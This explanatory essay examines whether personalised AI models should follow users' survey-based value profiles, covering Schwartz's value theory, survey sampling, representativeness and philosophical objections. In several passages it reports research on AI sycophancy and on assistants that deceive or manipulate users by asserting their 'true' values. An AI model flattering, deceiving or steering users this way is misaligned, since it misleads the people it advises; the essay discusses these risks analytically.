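# Whose values should a personalised AI follow? Survey-based value profiles, stereotyping and disagreement

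## What a value profile is and what it is meant to represent

A value profile describes, in numbers or words, how much a person prioritises each of several broad goals, such as security, achievement or the welfare of family. Psychologists have long built such profiles from questionnaires. Researchers have begun giving them to AI assistants so that two people who ask the same question can each get advice that fits their own values. This is one form of personalised alignment, the adaptation of an AI's behaviour to the values or preferences of its user.

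A user is offered a better-paid job in a distant city, but her father is ill and lives ten minutes from her home. She asks an assistant whether to accept. If her profile puts care for family first, the assistant might treat her father's condition as the deciding fact and advise her to decline or ask for a later start. If her profile puts achievement first, it might advise her to accept and devote most of its answer to arranging his care from a distance. Both answers can mention every fact she supplied and contain no mistakes, but they give different weight to each consideration. The profile alone does not settle the matter, because a user who puts family first has a good reason to go if the higher salary would pay for a nurse.

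Questions like hers are common. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and classed about 38,000 of some 639,000 as requests for personal guidance. Of these requests, 26 per cent were about work and careers, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found a tension between values in a quarter of those seeking personal advice.

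One of the scenarios Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote for their tests is close to the job-and-parent case. The user has been offered a funded six-month residency, but also organises medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and helps at night with a sister's newborn twins. The user's profile ranks achievement and independence high and caring for others about average. Without the profile, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, recommended staying at home. It did the same when given only the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Every version that used the value profile recommended the residency. Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked this example as an illustration, so it shows that a profile can reverse the advice, but not how often that happens.

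### One set of values for everyone

AI assistants ordinarily apply the same values to every user. A language model first learns to predict how a piece of text continues, which does not by itself make its advice good or safe. The developer therefore collects human judgements of the model's answers, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how these choices go into a reward function, a formula that scores answers, and how further training adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly. Some raters would want the daughter to stay and others would want her to go. The reward function pools their ratings, so the trained model leans the same way for every user.

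Developers also write rules. Anthropic researchers, for instance, have argued that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In some training methods, a second AI model replaces the human raters and grades answers against written principles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh largely accept a single standard for factual questions, where people mostly agree on what a good answer is. They object to using one for career advice and social dilemmas, where a good answer depends on who is asking.

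Even an ordinary assistant will probably change its advice if the daughter writes that her father comes before any job. Personalised alignment supplies that information even if she doesn't think to mention it, and carries it over to her next question. For example, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system picks out the values relevant to a request and steers the answer towards those the user ranks high.

The developer, the public or the individual user could determine which values an AI follows. Under the arrangement just described, the developer does so by writing the rules and choosing the raters. To follow the public's values, a developer might survey a country and train the model towards its typical answers, or make a separate version for each of several populations. Making separate versions is a form of pluralistic alignment, the wider project of designing AI to serve people whose values differ,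 whether or not each person gets a different answer. To follow an individual user's values, the system could use a profile. A developer could also combine these approaches, for example by fixing the rules on safety and letting the profile guide advice about jobs. The developer still has influence over a system that follows the user, because it chooses the questionnaire and therefore the values on which users can differ.

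### Schwartz's circle of values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose a list of values from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1992 he defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. He derived them from three needs that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Because these needs are universal, he expected people everywhere to recognise the same values, even if they rank them differently.

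The values form a circle. Two values are close together if a person can pursue both in the same action, and far apart if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. For example, defying an authority can satisfy a wish for independence and excitement, which are neighbours, but it conflicts with conformity, which lies across the circle from both. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, where each shade runs into the next and the dividing lines are drawn for convenience. His original theory divided the circle into ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into 19, which fall into four larger groups called higher-order values. Three of the 19 lie on a border between groups.

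| Higher-order value | Values in the group |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence: the good of others before one's own interests | Benevolence–caring (the welfare of family and friends); benevolence–dependability (being someone they can rely on); universalism–concern (justice and equality for everyone); universalism–nature (protecting the environment); universalism–tolerance (understanding people unlike oneself) |
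| Conservation: order, self-restraint and resistance to change | Conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others); conformity–rules (obeying laws and obligations); tradition (keeping up customs and religion); security–societal (a stable society); security–personal (one's own safety) |
| Self-enhancement: one's own interests and success | Achievement (success by society's standards); power–dominance (control over people); power–resources (control through wealth) |
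| Openness to change: new ideas, actions and experiences | Self-direction–thought (forming one's own ideas); self-direction–action (making one's own decisions); stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| On a border | Humility (between self-transcendence and conservation); face, meaning public image (between conservation and self-enhancement); hedonism, meaning pleasure (between self-enhancement and openness to change) |

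The choice between a better job and looking after a sick father involves values on opposite sides of this circle. Looking after him expresses benevolence–caring, which belongs to self-transcendence, while the job appeals to achievement and power–resources, which belong to self-enhancement. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the opposition between these two groups as one of the two main dimensions of the structure, the other being openness to change against conservation. These oppositions are only tendencies. Many people rate both family and success highly, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so a value does not always conflict most with the one drawn directly opposite it.

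The finer division can matter for advice, because a single score for "security" can hide differences between its parts. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who cared about the stability of society tended to expect harm from immigration, but concern for personal safety did not predict that expectation.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the theory on 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them university students. Their analysis distinguished the 19 values and placed them largely in the predicted order. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch) later covered 53,472 people and found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found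 support for all 19 among 9,590 people in China. The exact number is less certain, however, because in Schwartz's own review of 90 samples, the answers separated all 19 values in 65 per cent. The broad layout of the circle is better supported than each of its divisions, so a system that acts on a small difference between two neighbouring values is relying on the weaker part of the theory.

### What the questionnaires ask

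Schwartz measures the 19 values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The current version has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. One portrait in the 2012 version describes a man who thinks it very important to help the people dear to him, and another describes a man who values great success. The daughter in the example might answer "very much like me" to both, and her profile would then depend on the remaining items and on how her ratings compare with her own average. Schwartz uses portraits because many people have never put their values into words, and he assumes that they can still recognise those values in somebody else.

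The World Values Survey (WVS) is meant to compare societies and follow them over time, whereas the PVQ produces a ranking of one person's goals. Since 1981, its researchers have interviewed representative national samples in almost 120 societies about work, family, religion, politics, immigration and other topics. An eighth round began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. One item in the WVS questionnaire for 2017–2021 is directly relevant to the job-and-parent case. Respondents state how far they agree that adult children have a duty to look after their parents over the long term.

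Australians split almost evenly on it. In the data file behind IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of surveys, 589 of 1,813 respondents agreed, 608 disagreed and 596 chose the middle option. These are raw counts, not weighted to give national estimates, but the division is clear. A developer who wanted the Australian public to set the assistant's values would find no majority on this question, and knowing a user's nationality would be little help in guessing her view.

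The item is also a different kind of question from a PVQ portrait. An opinion about what children owe their parents is an attitude, a judgement on one subject. Two people can agree with the statement for different reasons, such as benevolence, tradition or respect for rules. WVS answers can therefore show a good deal about where a user stands on the issues in the questionnaire, but less about the goals she would bring to other issues.

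### Values and preferences

Preferences are narrower still. A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across many situations, while a preference ranks particular options. For example, wanting to be successful is a value, while liking "take the job" more than "stay" is a preference. People can have the same preference because of different values. One user wants the job for its prestige, another to pay for her father's nurse, and a third to live somewhere new. A system that has recorded only their choices cannot distinguish these users, so it will wrongly predict what at least one of them wants when the next offer brings prestige without money.

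AI research often treats values and preferences as the same thing. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. They trace this habit to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer people's goals from their behaviour. Poole and Jahanbakhsh favour values instead. They argue that preferences collected in one setting are fragments, whereas values should carry over to situations nobody foresaw, which come up all the time when people seek advice.

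A preference between two answers reflects the details of the case, such as the father's illness, but a value profile is too broad to include them. The PVQ was deliberately written without reference to any setting, and Schwartz notes that a person's priorities at work or within the family may vary around the general ones. Priorities can also shift temporarily. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some of them first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything, and their reported values shifted towards personal goals by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with people who had read a fixed text. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. A profile that a user fills in halfway through a decision may therefore reflect the conversation she has just had as well as her lasting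 priorities.

### What "representative" can refer to

Descriptions of these systems often call something "representative", which can mean three different things. A survey sample can represent a population, if the people surveyed resemble the people the survey is used to draw conclusions about. A profile can represent a user, if its scores capture what that user actually prioritises. An AI's answer can represent a profile, if the advice reflects the scores. Good sampling is evidence only that the sample represents the population.

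A survey sample can represent a country, and an assistant's answer can represent a user's profile, even when the profile does not represent the user. Suppose a polling firm draws 1,000 adults at random and all of them reply. A hundred overstate their devotion to family by one point because they answer as they feel good sons and daughters should. Another hundred understate it by one point because they are worn out after a hard week of caring for someone. The errors cancel, so the national average is exactly right, but 200 profiles are wrong. One is Ana's, which ranks family first although she has put her career first for twenty years. When she asks about the job, the assistant follows her profile exactly and advises her to stay near her father.

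Ben fills in the same questionnaire on a careers website, where the volunteers are far more ambitious than the country at large. Nobody could estimate national values from their answers, but Ben answered candidly, and his own profile correctly puts achievement first. He may still get poor advice. If training has left the model leaning towards caring and cautious answers, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect of the models they tested, it may tell him to stay despite his profile.

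The profiles come from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran their tests on only 152 of them, eight for each of the 19 values, selected to be as different from one another as possible. This is a sensible way to test whether a method works for unusual users, but an average over those 152 people does not estimate how well the method would serve the American public.

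## Deciding whether stated values are the right thing to follow

A builder has to decide whether an assistant should follow a user's values at all before working out how to measure them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out six things an AI system could follow. The third column of the table applies each to the daughter with a job offer in a distant city and a sick father close to home.

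| What the AI follows | Definition | In the daughter's case | Gabriel's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | It does what she tells it to do | She asks for an acceptance letter and gets one | Literal obedience can defeat her purpose, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
| Expressed intentions | It does what she means | The letter requests a later start, because she has mentioned her father's operation | She may intend something mistaken or harmful |
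| Revealed preferences | It does what her behaviour suggests she prefers | She has opened every advert for jobs in other cities, so it urges her to go | People choose things that harm them, and some have learned to want too little |
| Informed preferences | It does what she would want if she were rational and informed | It advises her as if she already knew how her father's illness will develop | Someone has to correct her actual preferences, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm |
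| Interests | It does what is objectively good for her | It weighs her health, income and friendships, whatever she says about them | Something can be good for her and still wrong other people |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as a person or a society defines that | It also considers what she owes her father | People disagree about moral principles and about who may choose them |

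Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other five. For example, a principle could let people direct an AI as they wish unless that would harm someone else.

A survey answer does not fit exactly into any of these rows. It is closest to a stated preference, but it covers a person's whole life rather than a particular choice. It is not an instruction, because the person has not asked for anything. It is not a revealed preference, since Gabriel takes those from behaviour, or an informed one, since nobody has checked what the person knows. It does not belong in the last row either, because Gabriel uses "values" for moral standards that should govern the AI, whereas Schwartz uses it for the goals a person puts first. As Poole and Jahanbakhsh note, Schwartz's values are descriptive, and none of them is good or bad in itself. A man who ranks control over other people highest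 has reported something true about himself, but it does not follow that an AI ought to help him get it.

An assistant can treat such an answer as evidence. If a request is vague, the profile helps it guess what the user means or would want if she knew more. Poole and Jahanbakhsh go further and make the profile the target. They aim to make a response's priorities match the user's scores, and say they are not trying to predict her choices or win her agreement. By that standard, a response can do well even if she thinks it is wrong. Most objections to stated values are much stronger when the profile is used as a target than when it is used as evidence.

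### What alignment research usually follows

Researchers seldom make this choice openly. Smart and colleagues, whose review appeared in August 2026, started from four papers on training models with human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, sorted them by number of citations, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

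They judged that 82 per cent of the papers treat preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 per cent start from principles. They also judged that 90 per cent treat values as measurable, assuming that researchers can record them as data with negligible loss of precision.

The choice of papers made a high figure for preferences likely, because all four starting papers train models on human judgements and researchers who cite them often use the same methods. The readers also had to interpret papers that rarely define their terms. On both questions, two readers gave the same answer more than 85 per cent of the time, but some matches would be expected by chance because one answer was much more common. After a correction for this, agreement was only moderate (0.47 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect). The review is good evidence of a focus on preferences in the best-known work on learning from feedback,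 but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole.

A value profile replaces preferences with values, but it still assumes that 19 numbers can record them. Smart and colleagues object to that assumption too, because they think values get their meaning from particular situations and cultures. They criticise Schwartz's theory for treating values as a fixed, universal set. The surveys in dozens of cultural groups answer part of this objection, because they found most of the same distinctions in most places. But they cannot show that two people with the same score for tradition would want the same thing from an adviser.

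### The argument for stated values

The case for following stated values assumes that people have authority over their own lives, that users can inspect and correct a stated profile, and that survey answers are less impulsive than clicks. If these assumptions hold, an assistant advising someone on her private affairs should weigh considerations the way she says she would, rather than the way her clicks or its developer's opinions suggest.

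**Authority.** The daughter has to live with the decision, so it is hers to make. An assistant that quietly weighs her options by someone else's idea of a good life takes part of that decision away from her. But the assistant doesn't have to share her priorities. A friend who openly tells her that she cares too much about her career still leaves the decision to her, and an assistant can do the same.

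It is also unclear which of her statements the assistant should follow. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences exist at several layers, and that a system which follows a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. An old profile can also misrepresent what someone wants now. Suppose the daughter put achievement first in March and writes in November that her father comes before work this year. An assistant that followed the March profile would be using her old answers to override her current priorities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) holds that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. That is plausible when somebody asks for an angry resignation letter at midnight, but even then the assistant can point out the conflict and leave the choice to her. The premise therefore supports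 using a profile to fill gaps in what she has said today, but not to override it. It also supports Poole and Jahanbakhsh's condition that users give informed consent to profiling and can withdraw it.

A profile of 19 named values is much easier for a user to check than a record of her behaviour, because she can read "achievement: high" and disagree. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, so she could not easily tell where a system went wrong in what it learned from her clicks.

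People do not always notice errors in their own recorded answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. The researchers then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the wording of two statements, and asked participants to read out their ratings and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Participants with strong feelings about a statement were somewhat more likely to notice, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals where they had chosen an end of the scale.

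How often people notice altered answers depends on the design of the test. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of altered answers to a political survey, reports that participants corrected 12 per cent of the changes in one experiment and 41 per cent in another. The lower figure came from a conjuring trick with paper. This may explain the difference, because few people expect such a trick, whereas they are used to computers that malfunction. Users might therefore be more suspicious of a profile on a screen. But these studies reversed opinions completely, and a typical scoring error would move a value only a few places up or down, which is presumably harder to spot.

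Explanations can make checking worse. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then showed them its conclusions about their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, although its estimates tended to overstate self-direction and understate tradition. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on the AI's explanations of its reasoning. A profile that users can inspect still has a real advantage over click data, but a builder should not take a user's silence as confirmation. Asking the user a few of the questions again would be a better check than showing her the result and an "OK" button.

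As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes, a person can click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting her values. Ratings of AI answers have a similar weakness. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that people say they want accuracy and honesty from AI, but in the moment reward answers that agree with them. Training on those ratings produces sycophancy, a tendency to flatter the user or agree with her instead of giving good advice. A questionnaire that the user fills in beforehand can record a wish for honesty that her later ratings would not show.

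Stated values can still reflect social pressure. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that when someone puts career before relationships, her behaviour looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to social pressure. Her questionnaire rating for a portrait of an ambitious man is just as ambiguous. A questionnaire also does not fully exclude the mood of the moment, since Rahman and colleagues changed people's reported values with a single conversation. The premise establishes that stated values are less impulsive than clicks, but not that they are free from pressure or that they predict what people will choose.

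### Objections to stated values

A woman who marks "very much like me" beside a portrait of an ambitious man has described herself, but she has not asked anyone to advise her as an ambitious person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system treats her description as that request, because its prompt names the values selected from her profile and tells the model to align its recommendations with them. The best defence of this is that the portraits describe what a person considers important, and not merely how he behaves. Somebody who works late out of habit and wishes she didn't can truthfully answer that the portrait is unlike her. So a woman who gives a high rating does report a goal, but not what she wants an adviser to do about it.

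People answer differently when a survey asks them about the adviser. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had imagined instructing an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Respondents often distinguished what the AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which the PVQ cannot record. They were English-speaking crowdworkers writing a few unprepared sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about people in general. But the study suggests an easy remedy, which is to ask users both what their values are and what role they want those values to play in the advice.

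That question matters most to people who want to be challenged. Suppose the daughter knows that she puts work first, admits it on the questionnaire, and has already missed two of her father's hospital appointments. She might want an assistant that pushes back. A system that matches its advice to her profile would instead make it easier for her to stay as she is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises models trained on a fixed set of preferences for continuing to serve those preferences while the user and the world change.

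A defender of stated values can answer that people can also say they want to be challenged, and some of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study asked for unpopular views. If the assistant challenged everyone who put work first, including those who had thought about it and were content, the developer would be deciding which traits need correcting. This reply works only if the system asks users whether they want to be challenged, because the PVQ alone cannot distinguish a user who is proud of her ambition from one who is trying to restrain it.

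Values can also rest on ignorance or on bad circumstances, and these need different treatment. Ignorance distorts preferences more than broad values. If the daughter wrongly believes that she could not afford a flat in the new city, she may prefer to stay. Learning the truth could reverse that preference without changing how much she cares about success or family. The assistant only has to give her the facts.

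Bad circumstances can also shape what people value. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Suppose the daughter's family always told her that daughters do not leave. She may now sincerely rank tradition high and independence low, and more information might not change this. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, when people adapt to an oppressive environment, their new preferences are no more informed or rational than their old ones, so a rule that favours the better-informed preference gives no reason to follow one over the other.

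A score doesn't show how someone came to hold a value, and many people rank tradition high after careful thought. An assistant that lowered their scores would be condescending to them, and would still miss some of the people it was trying to help. It is more defensible to keep her weights and suggest more options, such as paid carers, a delayed start or a trial month in the new city. She may reject these for the same reasons that shaped her profile, so the objection still has some force. But it applies equally to clicks, ratings and instructions, which come from the same person in the same circumstances.

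General priorities also do not settle particular cases. A man can put family above money and still refuse to give up a year's salary to attend a cousin's birthday lunch. How much a value should count depends on how much of it is at stake, and a questionnaire that mentions no situation cannot record that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in which a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against one another in the context, and then chooses. A profile offers only a rough guide to the weighing. Sometimes a person may be unable to weigh the options, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

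The profile can still help an assistant choose its questions. A doctor who knows that a patient fears dependence more than pain does not yet know which operation to recommend, but she knows what to ask about. Similarly, an assistant with the daughter's profile could ask what the promotion would lead to, or who else could sit with her father. This is a good defence of using a profile as evidence, but a much weaker one of using it as a target, because the system is then supposed to reproduce the general priorities in its answer, whether or not they suit the case.

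Some values are about how other people should live. Gabriel warns that people have preferences about the sexuality and private behaviour of others, and that an AI that automatically counted these preferences could restrict those people's freedom. Schwartz's list includes several values of this kind. Schwartz defines power–dominance as control over people, and someone who values tradition or obedience to rules may want others to conform as well. A mother who ranks tradition first might ask how to respond to her grown son, who has left the family's religion, but her authority over her own life does not extend to his.

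Her profile can still help with the decisions that are hers, such as whether to keep inviting him to religious holidays or how to tell him that she is sad. It gives the assistant no reason to help her pressure him. But the boundary between one person's decisions and another's is seldom this clear. The daughter's decision also changes the life of her father, who hasn't filled in a questionnaire. This is one reason an assistant needs some minimum standards that do not come from its user's profile.

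### Alternatives to taking the answers as given

If stated values can be uninformed, adapted or too general, an assistant could follow improved versions of them. The oldest proposal of this kind is to work out what the user would value if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully, and then follow that. This gives the right result in easy cases. If the daughter would drop her plan on learning that her father's treatment ends next month, nobody would want an assistant to help her with the plan without telling her.

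Harder cases can't be settled by information alone. Edelman and colleagues ask what counts as "full information", and which conditions distort a choice so much that an adviser should ignore it. Economists and philosophers have tried to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias or addiction, but this requires ideas about human flourishing and authenticity that come from outside the preferences. Gabriel similarly says that this approach needs a corrective lens and so is no longer strictly empirical. The correction also doesn't guarantee a decent result, because someone who is fully informed and reasons well can still have cruel or self-destructive goals.

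Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet the standards of its role. For a general-purpose assistant, they take this to mean the ideal of a good assistant, not the preferences of any one person. Similarly, a good accountant finds out what her clients want, but their wishes do not define good accounting. They believe that much existing training already works this way. When a rater judges whether an answer is helpful or harmless, she is applying a standard for AI answers, not reporting what she would like for herself.

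In their sketch, a good assistant stays uncertain about what the user values and does not assume that her priorities at work also hold at home. It respects her values, lets them change without manipulating them, and respects other people's values too. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better.

They disagree on this last point with Poole and Jahanbakhsh, whose system recommended the residency to a user with strong achievement scores. The disagreement is about whether a lopsided profile makes a choice easy. If it does, the recommendation simply follows from the user's own priorities. If her neighbours' medicine and her career resist comparison, the system has invented an answer and attributed it to her. A profile cannot settle this, because it records only how highly she rates each value, not whether she is willing to trade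 one for another. The cautious course is to tell her which choice her stated priorities favour and why she might still decide otherwise.

The weakness of the role-based view is that it leaves much of the role undefined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer suggestions but think society should negotiate the standards. Until it does, the developer decides what a good assistant is. The view is most useful for distinguishing the standards of the role, which govern how the assistant behaves, from the profile, which gives it information about the person it is helping.

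Edelman and colleagues (December 2025) want systems to record values together with the reasons for them, in what they call thick models of value. For example, besides noting that the daughter ranks family first, a system might record that she does not want her father to face his illness alone. That reason is more useful to an assistant than the ranking when circumstances change. If her brother moves in with their father, her score for family stays the same, but she has much less reason to stay.

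They do not think that writing values down in ordinary language is enough. In their example, an AI is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could conclude that helping means supplying the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions, and the word "helpful" does not specify which. A value profile given to a model as a list of labels and short definitions has the same problem.

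One method they recommend comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which defines values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental", meaning that people do not hold them only as a means to something else. As Edelman and colleagues describe the method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell her what the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on whether she could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

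That is encouraging evidence for one way to set shared rules for a chatbot, but it does not establish that the interviews capture what any one participant cares about, as a personal profile must. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. In the meantime, a builder could use the simplest part of the idea by letting users add a sentence explaining the values they rank highest.

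### Who does the idealising

Each of these alternatives needs somebody to decide which of a user's values are real, informed or worth keeping, and much can depend on that decision. The same method admits only values that are not a means to something else, so Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of what an interviewer should leave out. Schwartz, however, counts power–resources, which is control through wealth, as one of his 19 basic values. A user who ranked it first would find it in her Schwartz profile but not in the other. She might agree, after some thought, that she wants money only for the security it brings, or she might say that she simply wants to be rich and that the designers have confused her values with their own.

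Idealisation can lead to paternalism, or steering people for their own good without their agreement. A developer that corrects its users' values can override any of them and still claim to follow what they "really" want. It may also have a commercial interest in the result, for example in concluding that a user values long conversations with her assistant. The problem remains if the model makes the corrections instead. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant which tries to infer "true" values without principled limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto its user.

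A developer also can't rely on users to object when an assistant misreads their values. Hall and colleagues' participants defended moral positions they had never taken, because a piece of paper appeared to show that they had. An assistant might get the same result by telling the daughter, warmly and confidently, that deep down she values family more than work. Her agreement would then look like proof that it had read her correctly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matched to a person's values is probably more persuasive, so a mistaken or self-serving reading could do more harm than generic advice would.

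Kazeev and Phan predict that even a system that aims only at good outcomes for its users would learn to deceive them. For example, exaggerating a treatment's chances of success may lead a patient to keep taking it. They call paternalism the mirror image of sycophancy, because it deceives people to improve their lives rather than to win their approval. They propose making honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. An assistant may still choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, but it may not make things up.

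The daughter has the best claim to idealise her own values. An assistant can help by supplying facts, asking for her reasons and pointing out where her request conflicts with her profile, as long as it changes the profile only when she tells it to. Even this help has some influence on her, as Rahman and colleagues' experiment with a neutral chatbot showed. If she revises her profile during such a conversation, the system should ask her again on another day before saving the change.

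## Collecting survey answers and scoring them as a profile

A builder who uses stated values needs only a user's own answers to build that user's profile. But the builder will usually want other people's answers too, to set a default for users who skip the questionnaire, to see whether a user is unusual, or to test the system before release. Who answered matters a great deal for those purposes.

### Whom to ask

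To draw a probability sample, researchers select at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of addresses. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so the researchers can calculate how far their result is likely to be from the truth. The European Social Survey uses this method. Its 2023–2024 round, described in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), aimed to cover everyone aged 15 or over in private households and surveyed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. It included a 21-item version of the PVQ, so a European builder can get national data on Schwartz's values without running a survey.

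Some people selected for the survey decline to take part, so its organisers publish weights that count people from under-represented groups more heavily. If young men answered half as often as everyone else, each young man who did answer would count about twice. This works only if the young men who answered resemble those who didn't.

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for money. Recruiting through a panel is much quicker and cheaper, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh recruited their 959 Americans this way, through the website Prolific. To make a panel sample resemble a country, researchers usually set quotas. They accept people from each group, such as women or people over 65, until the group's share of the sample matches its share of the population.

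People call both probability samples and quota samples "nationally representative". For a probability sample, the term means that practically everyone in the country could have been drawn, with known odds. For a quota sample, it means that the people in it match the country on the traits that had quotas. A 70-year-old who takes paid surveys online counts towards the quota for 70-year-olds whether or not her values are typical of people her age.

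In some countries, a panel may not have enough people to fill the quotas. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found only dozens of Prolific participants in Singapore and in China, and hundreds in Japan and in South Korea, so they hired local firms to recruit instead. They accepted only people with some familiarity with language models, and they do not claim to have reproduced any national population. They wanted enough people of each age, gender, region or ethnic group to see how values vary within a country.

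Even a perfect random sample says little about small groups. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 people from a country where a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population. The sample will contain about 50 members of that minority. If half of them agree that adult children must look after their parents, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. The true share could easily be 36 per cent or 64 per cent. For the sample as a whole, the margin is only 3 points. Getting the minority's margin down to 3 points would take about 1,070 of its members, and so a sample of more than 21,000 people, unless the researchers deliberately recruited extra members of that group. The formula also covers only the luck of the draw. Applied to a panel of volunteers it gives the same 14 points, and leaves out any error that comes from who volunteers.

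Quotas do not necessarily make a panel more representative on traits they leave out. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this for panels of citizens who discuss public policy, in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a miniature population and used a selection program to draw 250 panels of 40 under each set of rules. They then checked how closely each panel matched the pool on concern about climate change. The figures below convert their error measure into seats, meaning how many of the 40 members would have to be replaced by someone with a different level of concern.

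| How the program chose the panel | Average mismatch, in seats out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven traits, including age, gender, education and region | 3.8 |
| The same quotas, plus political party | 3.6 |
| The same quotas, plus party and climate concern itself | 1.4 |

Party and climate concern were moderately associated in this pool, yet a quota on party barely helped. The test slightly understates how useful demographic quotas can be, because a random draw from the pool had no skewed recruitment to correct. Quotas would probably help more on a panel full of young graduates. Climate concern is also a single attitude, not a set of values. Still, a builder who needs a sample balanced on values should not expect age and sex quotas to provide it.

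Combinations of values are even harder for a sample to cover. There are 969 ways to pick a top three from 19 values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's sample had 959 people. Values that sit close together on Schwartz's circle tend to go together, so the people a sample misses will mostly be those whose priorities lie on opposite sides of it, such as someone who puts both religious custom and excitement above everything else. If one adult in 1,000 has a given combination, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 will contain nobody who has it, although over a quarter of a million people in the United States would. Even a sample with exactly the right number of women over 65 may not include anyone with that combination.

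This matters most when a builder uses the sample to decide which profiles are plausible. If a system treated an unusual profile as a probable mistake because nobody in the survey had answered that way, it would be wrong about the users for whom a personal profile is most useful.

### One's own values or the community's

A questionnaire can ask people what they value or what they think the people around them value. The second kind of question is tempting for AI developers because a few well-informed people could in principle describe a whole community. Yao and colleagues (October 2026) asked the same people both kinds of question.

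The Re3Culture dataset covers 924 participants: 210 from China, 186 from Japan, 186 from South Korea and 342 from Singapore. Each filled in the 21-item PVQ twice, once for themselves and once as they thought most people in their culture would. Participants also chose realistic questions that they thought would bring out their culture's values, picked and ranked the values that should decide the answer, and wrote a reply. They did this from both perspectives too, 6,402 times in all. They were told to report the community's view even where they disagreed with it, and to avoid stereotypes.

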